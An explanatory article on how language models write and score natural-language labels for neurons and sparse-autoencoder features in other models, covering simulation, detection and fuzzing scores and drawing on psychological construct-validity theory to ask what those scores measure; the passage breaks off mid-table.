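# Validating automated natural-language labels for internal model features

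## How internal features get their labels

Automated labels are short texts in which one language model describes what an internal part of another language model responds to. A typical label is "references and citations in academic writing". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote it for one of 46,080 units that researchers had extracted from a layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The label appears on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units. Labels like this are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by dividing the network into components and finding out what each one does. The model being studied is called the subject model, and the model that writes the label is called the explainer, although people can write labels too.

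### Activations, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which later layers use. Some layers treat each position in the list separately, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "neuron" only for positions in these layers. A neuron has one activation on each token, and anyone labeling it looks for what the tokens with high activations have in common.

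The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A short label for a polysemantic neuron has to either list unrelated things or leave some of them out.

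The usual explanation is superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more properties of the text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, which is a combination of neurons. The properties then interfere with one another, since the presence of one looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference does little harm when the properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a very small network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions.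 At 90% sparsity it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, so the directions could not all line up with the two neurons.

Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues tried training models in which so few neurons were active at once that superposition could not occur, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a simple example. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text is always in one of four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers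 the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Redesigning the subject model therefore seemed unpromising to the group, and they decomposed its activations after training instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a very large set, called the dictionary. It approximates x, the list of activations on one token, as b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, fᵢ(x) is the strength of unit i on this token, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction and the total strength of the units. The second penalty pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any given token.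 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), describes a later variant that keeps only the k largest strengths.) Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as 4,096 units in this way. Anthropic, the AI company that published the work, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among the things that separate units represent.

Like a neuron, each of these units has one activation on every token, so the same methods can label both, and the word "feature" covers either. Autoencoder features are labeled more often today because they tend to have fewer unrelated meanings. However, they don't capture everything in the subject model, so even a perfect set of labels would leave part of it undescribed. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model,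 produced reconstructions that accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Why machines write the labels

Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand. In 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead, and the company released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The project showed that people no longer had to read the texts for each neuron. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse overall than human ones.

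Autoencoders then produced too many features for people to label by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released autoencoders for every layer of seven models. Those for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 features for each of its 64 layers, or some five million features at a single sparsity setting.

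People can label only a small fraction of so many features. When the research group EleutherAI compared human and model labels in July 2024, the models labelled 350 features and one researcher labelled 35. The group estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. A few months later, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. At that price, checking labels is more of a constraint than writing them.

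### The labelling loop

Paulo and colleagues' procedure is typical. They first run the subject model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly. Some features drop out at this stage. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times.

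For each remaining feature, the researchers pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active. They mark the activating tokens, note how strongly the feature activates on each, and ask the explainer for a short description. In an example from EleutherAI, the marked phrases in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most people would answer "idioms", and a capable explainer should too. Real cases are often less clear-cut. For a feature active on phrases like "will return to", "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' study wrote a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

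A scorer model, often the same model as the explainer (as in most of EleutherAI's experiments), then tests the label. It receives the label and texts that the explainer has not seen. The feature is active in only some of these texts. Using only the label, the scorer predicts which ones or, in some versions, how strongly the feature is active on each token. The label scores higher when these predictions are closer to the recorded activations.

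In this basic form of the loop, the explainer has no access to the subject model's internal workings. It generalises from a few dozen snippets, so its label depends heavily on which snippets it gets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* made well known, shows the difficulty. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, so Templeton's team named it after the bridge, but its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. According to a set of reader's notes, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, the name gives "a false sense of security", because most of the feature's activations are on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions are defensible, since the name fits the strong activations, which affect the subject model's behaviour the most, but fits the typical activation badly.

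Some pipelines give the explainer more information, such as the tokens that a feature makes more likely as the next output. A different approach, the natural language autoencoder, describes the whole list of activations on a token instead of one feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) says that these descriptions "confabulate". Bazzani and Mossing (2026) are among those trying to reduce the false claims, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

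### What people use labels for

The simplest use of labels is search. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents insurance fraud can look for the phrase among the labels instead of reading through millions of lists of snippets. Researchers often search for a feature in order to steer the model with it. They change the model's activations during a run by adding a multiple of the feature's direction: h becomes h + αd, with a positive α to strengthen the feature and a negative α to suppress it. When Templeton's team held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. *Qwen-Scope* gives a more practical example, in which a model answering an English prompt drifted into Chinese halfway through. The researchers ranked the features by their activation on the faulty answer, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed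 it, after which the answer stayed in English. They needed some description of the features to recognize the right one in the ranking.

Labels also make circuits readable. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some behaviour. EleutherAI labelled every feature in a circuit that other researchers had found underlying a classifier of short biographies. One feature late in the circuit was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no pattern. It produced a sensible label only after it received a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself". The feature's role was to influence what the model wrote next, which the texts that activated it did not show.

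Researchers also use label scores to compare autoencoders, reasoning that the features in a good dictionary should be easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses automated labelling as part of its evidence for the method, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still includes an automated labelling score among its measures. A flaw in the scoring does more damage here than a wrong entry in a search index, because it can determine which autoencoders people build next. The 2023 paper also mentions "enumerative safety", a much more demanding hope that depends on the labels being reliable. It would use a complete list of a model's features, in terms people can understand, to guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

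### The "stop" feature

While working on the GPT-2 neurons, Leo Gao of OpenAI came across a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that the automated labels were too broad. As Gao and colleagues later described it, the neuron is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a label that covers every "stop" gets a high score. EleutherAI turned the case into a teaching example, with slightly different words and a second wrong label. Imagine a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The correct label says exactly that. A label that is too broad would be "the word stop", and one that is too narrow would be "stop after don't". The three lead to different expectations about when the feature is active:

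| Text | Feature | Correct label | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | active | active | active | active |
| The rain won't stop | active | active | active | inactive |
| Meet me at the bus stop | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| The train left early | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |

All three labels give the right answer on the first and last texts, so a test made up of such texts could not distinguish between them. "Won't stop" is needed to show that the narrow label is wrong, and "bus stop" to show that the broad one is.

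The example is easy because it specifies what the feature does, which we don't know in advance for real features. One feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, "scientific publications" and a longer one about in-text citation markers in academic writing. Testing the feature on a page of scientific prose without citations would help decide between them.

Templeton's team tested labels by hand for a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. At each step, they chose text for which two plausible labels implied different results. The feature was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, which ruled out a label confined to Python. It was inactive on a typo in ordinary English, but active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, where nothing was misspelled. "Errors in code" therefore fit better than "typos in code", though the team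 did not claim that the feature covers every kind of error.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature description "is a hypothesis about its behavior". They class a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is a selection of activating examples, and every label has only that evidence when the explainer produces it. The labelling loop then adds a score, which one model computes from the label another model wrote, using texts the researchers chose. This still leaves open whether the label is right.

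## How labels are scored

Scoring methods differ mainly in what the scorer must predict from the label. In the original method, simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. In most later methods, the scorer answers an easier yes-or-no question about a passage or a few marked words in it, which takes much less compute.

### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023. They labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to score them. They ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short excerpts and, for each neuron, ranked the excerpts by the neuron's highest activation in each. GPT-4 wrote each neuron's label from excerpts near the top of its ranking.

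The scoring set was half top-ranked excerpts and half random excerpts, a mixture known as "top-and-random". Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain nothing to predict. If the set contained only top excerpts, a label that fits almost any text would do well. Short labels also describe polysemantic neurons poorly, and according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers included top excerpts partly to see how well their method would work if someone solved that problem. The scores they reported on random excerpts alone were lower.

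For each excerpt, the simulator receives the label, the tokens and a few solved examples from other neurons. It gives each token a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 stands for the neuron's maximum activation. The researchers average all eleven possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the simulator assigns to it, rather than taking the most likely one. Comments in OpenAI's released code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*) give the example of a simulator that puts 10% on 0, 70% on 1 and 20% on 2. The predicted activation is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1.

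Sending a separate prompt for each token to get these probabilities is slow, so the researchers devised an "all at once" version. The prompt contains the whole excerpt with the word "unknown" after each token, and the researchers look up the simulator's probability for each number at each "unknown". This takes a single pass through the model, but it only works if the model's provider reveals probabilities for the text of the prompt.

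The next step is calibration, which fits a straight line to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 scale into the neuron's own units. Finally, the score is the Pearson correlation between the real and predicted activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

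Suppose the real activations on six tokens are (0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 3) and the simulator predicts (0, 2, 8, 0, 0, 2). Both averages are 2. The numerator is 54 and the two sums of squares are 66 and 48, so r = 54/√(66 × 48) = 0.96. Now suppose a label is too broad and leads the simulator to predict (0, 8, 8, 0, 0, 8). This wrongly predicts activation on the second token and is much too high on the last. The numerator is now 48 and the sums of squares are 66 and 96, so r = 0.60. That is still about four times the average score of GPT-4's labels in 2023. EleutherAI later criticised simulation for scoring broad labels too highly.

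The correlation r would stay the same if the simulator doubled all its predictions or added 1 to each. Calibration therefore has no effect on the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards, as Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Calibration does matter for ablation scoring, which takes more compute. In this check, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how far the subject model's output probabilities shift. A label gets 1 if nothing changes, and 0 if the predictions distort the output as much as replacing every activation with the neuron's average would. Predictions on the wrong scale would lower this score even if they were perfectly correlated with the real activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which uses both scores on image-recognition networks, rescales its predictions for ablation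 scoring only. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring, and mostly used correlation.

OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the excerpts and calculates one correlation. Averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt would give different results. Suppose the six tokens above came from two excerpts of three tokens each. The broad label's predictions would have a correlation of 0.5 in the first excerpt and 1 in the second, where the predictions (0, 0, 8) are exactly proportional to the real activations (0, 0, 3). The average would be 0.75. The pooled score is only 0.60 because it reflects the simulator's prediction of 8 for both active tokens, whose real activations were 9 and 3. Pooling also uses excerpts in which the neuron is never active. These have no correlation of their own, since the formula would divide by zero, but predicting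 activation in them lowers the pooled score.

### The results in 2023

The average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's files and got a similar average, 0.160. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when OpenAI used larger subject models. Only about 1,000 labels reached 0.8, a score OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top excerpts.

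The low scores were partly due to the explainer, since labels written by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's, and scores rose slowly as the team tried more capable explainers. The contractors also judged labels directly and tended to prefer those with higher scores. This was a useful check because when the same model writes and scores labels, they might score well because of wording that the model can use but that means nothing to people.

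Revising the labels also raised the average score. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, the researchers recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label based on the results. Templeton's team did something similar by hand with the code-error feature.

Changing what GPT-4 had to describe improved scores much more. The team started with a random combination of neurons, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the combination so that its activations better fitted the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the final combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This supports the view that single neurons are the wrong thing to label, but the comparison favours the combinations because the procedure optimised them for the same score it reported.

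### Detection, fuzzing and balanced accuracy

Simulation seemed to take too much compute and to be too demanding a test for autoencoder features. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a very crude predictor would capture most of the variation in one by outputting its typical strength wherever the feature is active and zero everywhere else. On this view, a label mainly needs to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and a scorer can test that without estimating any strengths.

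In detection, the scorer receives the label and five short texts in random order. It answers 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. It doesn't need to identify the token responsible. The prompt includes solved examples that are not very strict. In one, the label is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The answer provided is 1 for a passage about a tackle and a guard, who play other positions, but 0 for one about a defensive end.

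Fuzzing uses the same format, but some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, the negative examples were texts that activated the feature, with the marks moved to other tokens. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed almost completely to recognise the wrong marks. In the version that Neuronpedia describes, the negative examples are texts in which the feature is inactive, with random tokens marked. These are probably easier to reject, because often nothing in the text relates to the label.

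The usual score for both tasks is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

EleutherAI used 50 positives and 20 negatives per feature for each task, drawing equal numbers of positives from each tenth of the feature's activation range. If a scorer accepts 40 of the 50 positives and rejects 18 of the 20 negatives, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85. Averaging the two rates corrects for the unequal numbers of positives and negatives. A scorer that accepted every text would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

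The four "stop" texts from the previous section can serve as a tiny detection test. The correct label has a balanced accuracy of 1. "The word stop" fits both positives but also one of the two negatives, so it scores 0.75. "Stop after don't" fits only one positive and neither negative, and also scores 0.75. Balanced accuracy therefore penalises labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow equally, provided that the test contains texts like "bus stop" and "won't stop".

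### Costs and agreement between scores

Paulo and colleagues expanded the test to 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Most of their experiments used features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both, so the scores depended on the labels.

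They also estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features with 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With the same model, detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than all-at-once simulation, the faster kind. Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores, which suggests that simulation benefits from a stronger model. However, the companies that sell the strongest closed models don't reveal the probabilities that all-at-once simulation needs. Simulating with Claude therefore costs the amount in the bottom row, more than 300 times the price of fuzzing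 with Llama.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation but are only partial substitutes for it. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. EleutherAI had earlier reported a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of fuzzing and detection scores. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on picking out the right tokens. When Claude replaced Llama as the simulator on a smaller set of 100 features, both correlations rose by about 0.06, so some of the disagreement is due to Llama's weakness as a simulator.

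The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One label describes URLs that contain query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where it is easy to tell a marked URL from a marked ordinary word. It scored 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the URL activate the feature, information the label doesn't include. Another label describes verbs that connect a subject to further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the marks point to words like "is". It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many passages contain such verbs and the label has too little detail to identify which ones activate the feature.

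Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 labels, these differences are too small to rank the three methods with much confidence, so the ratings don't support treating simulation as the standard for the other two. The researchers recommend using more than one score, partly because disagreements between scores help show what is wrong with a label.

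The same paper tests two even cheaper scores. Embedding scoring represents the meanings of the label and the texts as lists of numbers, then checks whether the label is closer to the activating texts than to the other texts. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features and is useful for filtering out bad labels, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32. Surprisal scoring checks whether the label makes activating texts more predictable to a language model, and its correlation was similar, at 0.34. The paper's intervention scoring instead concerns a feature's effects on the model's output.

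### Trained explainers and simulators

The explainers and simulators described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce trained models specifically for both jobs. They wanted to label all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron needed two labels because its activations can be negative as well as positive.

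Their main technique was to write many labels and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the explainer's suggestions included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a label about the capital letters "A" and "B", which scored 0.28. A third listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The average score of the top label rose predictably with the number of labels written, but with diminishing returns.

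Choosing among dozens of labels for each neuron requires a fast simulator. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to output an activation from 0 to 10 for every token directly, given only a label and a text, so it no longer needed a long prompt with solved examples. They first trained a simulator on unranked labels, then used it to select better labels for training a second one. They also trained the explainer on selected labels, using the best of 50 that GPT-4o mini wrote for each of 2,000 neurons. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer did as well as the original would have with 150. Labelling the whole model cost about $0.046 per neuron, including the scoring.

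On 100 neurons, the automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for labels by a human expert, and they scored higher on 75 of the neurons. OpenAI had found the opposite the year before. However, the comparison favored the automated labels. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three labels per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the explainer's, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The automated labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34.

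Scores also depend heavily on the simulator. The same automated labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it. Choi and colleagues warn that training could teach a simulator patterns that people can't follow, and that it might then give higher scores to labels that are less useful to human readers. Their scoring set was also less balanced than OpenAI's, with 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones, so the scores mostly concern strong activations.

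### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use simulation, especially for neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several models together to label polysemantic neurons, scores its labels by the correlation between real and simulated activations. For autoencoder features, detection and fuzzing are now more common. Paulo and colleagues released their code as a library called delphi, and other researchers use it with their own choice of scorer and metric. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), for instance, runs delphi's detection test with the subject model as the scorer. It reports F1, which combines the share of activating texts that the scorer finds with the share of its yes answers that are right. Chen found a flaw in the current version of delphi, which had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 activating texts in each feature's test.

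*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, uses its own form of detection. GPT-4o mini writes a label and then receives 14 new passages. Two are top-activating, two are sampled with a probability that depends on how strongly they activate the feature, and ten are random. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which applies the benchmark, each passage is 21 tokens long and counts as active if any token's activation exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum. The model lists the passages it predicts are active, or outputs "None".

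SAEBench reports plain accuracy, so its scores are skewed by the imbalance that EleutherAI corrected for, this time in favour of answering no. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a scorer that always answers "None" is right on 10 of 14 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore close to what a useless label can get, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

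Neuronpedia still offers *oai_token-act-pair*, a labelling method adapted from OpenAI's 2023 code, now with newer explainers. Its fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, is a balanced accuracy, and the site's description specifies 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The stored tests that Chen examined for GPT-2 Small used only 20 activating texts and 5 non-activating ones. The average score over 1,001 of these tests, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, was 0.838. However, the way the site cut and marked the texts revealed many of the answers, so this average is hard to take at face value. Many labels have no score. Chen found only one autoencoder on the site with many stored fuzzing tests, and the page for a typical Llama 3.1 8B feature shows a label from GPT-4o mini above the words "No Scores".

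Papers that use the same names for their scores may calculate them differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini Flash as the scorer and reports detection and fuzzing as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. It also reports a score called purity. For this score, the scorer rates how well each text in a set of ordinary texts fits the label, and the researchers check whether the texts that fit are the ones with the highest activations.

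Chen compared simulators on GPT-4's original labels and scoring excerpts for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's simulations had given an average score of 0.160. Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.125, and Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, gave 0.197. Because the labels were the same, the differences come entirely from the simulators.

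## What it means for a label to be valid

Different simulators can give the same labels quite different scores, so a simulation score depends on more than the label. Similarly, someone's score on an anxiety questionnaire may depend on how well they read and how they want to appear, as well as on how anxious they are. Psychologists call the property they want to measure, in this case anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score.

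### When there is no perfect criterion

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity in detail. Some tests have a criterion, an outcome that shows directly how well they work. For example, an employer can check whether people who do well on a block-moving test also do well at the job, without caring why. Psychologists need construct validation when no criterion fully captures the property they want to measure.

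Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations. For example, it might measure academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, but not with the students' social class or career aims.

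A detection score of 0.85 describes how well one scorer classified one set of texts. The claim that the label is accurate needs further support. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. For label accuracy, the network might include the predictions that correcting a mistake in a label raises its score, that swapping the labels of two unrelated features lowers both scores, and that people who read an accurate label can also predict the feature's activations. If one of these predictions failed, the fault could lie in the score, in the other measure or in the theory, so a single result would rarely be conclusive.

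Human judgement is evidence of whether a label is valid, but it isn't the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a test for "compulsive rigidity" that records whether patients count the dots in a drawing. A psychiatrist's rating of the same trait can also be wrong, as when the psychiatrist in their example rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If the test and the rating agree, we should conclude that both reflect something in common, not that either is the standard for the other. The same applies to the human ratings of 81 labels that Paulo and colleagues collected, since people can also miss a pattern or see one that isn't there.

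A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. People accepted thermometers at first because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch. Samples of the same material melted at almost the same temperature each time, and physicists developed a theory that explained why. Label scores could in principle become more trustworthy than human ratings in the same way, but they would need to show comparable regularities.

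Cronbach and Meehl also ask how valid a test is, rather than whether it "is valid". Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition isn't part of creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, about 36% of the variation is probably relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%, and more studies could narrow that range.

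### Validity belongs to interpretations

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that only an interpretation of test scores, or an action based on them, can be valid or invalid. The test itself is neither, because its scores also depend on who takes it and in what setting. Similarly, a detection score of 0.85 might be good evidence that a label separates activating texts from random web pages, but no evidence about what happens when someone strengthens the feature.

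Messick describes two threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of the construct. Most passages in the *SAEBench* test are random. If a feature is active only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", the label "the word stop" could get a perfect score, because a random passage will rarely contain "bus stop", where the label would be wrong. The test would not have measured whether the label excludes near misses.

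The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct changes the scores. This can make a test too easy, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness". The clues that Chen found in Neuronpedia's fuzzing texts are an example. It can also make a test too hard, as when a history exam uses such difficult language that poor readers fail it. EleutherAI's first fuzzing test was so hard for its scorer that even a perfect label would have scored badly.

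Messick sorts the evidence for an interpretation into six aspects:

| Aspect | What the evidence concerns | A case from feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items are relevant and cover the whole construct | EleutherAI draws activating texts equally from each tenth of a feature's activation range, so the test includes weak activations. |
| Substantive | Whether test-takers use the process that the theory assumes | A scorer should base its answers on the label. When Paulo and colleagues gave features random labels, detection scores fell to 0.51, so their scorer probably did. |
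| Structural | Whether the scoring rule combines the answers in a way that suits the construct | Balanced accuracy gave "the word stop" and "stop after don't" the same 0.75, although one is too broad and the other too narrow. |
| Generalizability | Whether scores hold across tasks, occasions and raters | Transluce's labels averaged 0.61 with a specially trained simulator and 0.38 with an ordinary one. |
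| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Detection had a rank correlation of 0.44 with simulation and 0.59 with human ratings. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores, especially if a flaw in the test causes harm | Researchers who choose autoencoders by label score may end up favouring features that are merely easy to describe. |

Psychologists often study generalizability with reliability coefficients, and the external aspect with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several properties, each measured in several ways.

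The consequential aspect is the most disputed. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the meaning of a score and the case for using it are "two incompatible concerns" and shouldn't both be called validity. Separating them helps with labels up to a point, because evidence that a label describes the right texts is different from evidence that a search engine for labels is worth building. But the intended use still determines which meaning matters, since search relies on what activates a feature and steering relies on its effects.

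### From a score to a decision

Messick's six aspects are a checklist that doesn't indicate where to begin. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a two-step procedure: state the claims that lead from the test to its use, then evaluate them. Kane distinguishes four kinds of inference, called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Suppose an insurance company wants to stop its chatbot from helping customers commit fraud. An engineer finds a feature with a label about insurance fraud and a detection score of 0.9, and plans to suppress it. The plan relies on four inferences. The scoring inference goes from the scorer's individual answers to the 0.9, and it fails if the test format revealed the correct answers. Generalization goes from this sample of texts and this scorer to others of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from the test setting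 to the one where the label will be used, here from web pages to customers' chats. It can fail even if the original score was right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified in chat data but that did not generalize to web text. The decision to suppress the feature assumes that doing so will reduce the chatbot's help with fraud without doing much other damage. A detection score provides no evidence for that assumption, so the engineer would do better to test the feature's effects than to score the label on another thousand texts.

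An argument like this is weak if it leaves out an important assumption. Messick points out that when Kane analyzed a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, he examined seven assumptions but not the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. Balanced accuracy raises a similar problem because it weights the two error rates equally, while the insurance company may care much more about missing fraudulent chats than about wrongly matching innocent ones.

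### Four things a score could measure

People use the same label scores as evidence for at least four constructs: how accurately the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, how accurately it describes the feature's effects on the output, how easy the feature is to describe, and how capable the explainer and scorer are.

A small invented case shows how all four can affect one number. A feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and it makes "until" more likely as the next word. The test has two activating texts, "Please don't stop until Friday" and "The rain won't stop until dawn", and two others, "Meet me at the bus stop" and "The train left early". The explainer's label is "stop, where something keeps going". A weak scorer accepts the text about Friday but doesn't realise that the rain keeps going, and it correctly rejects the other two. The balanced accuracy is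 ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. Any of the following changes would raise it to 1:

| Change | Label | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
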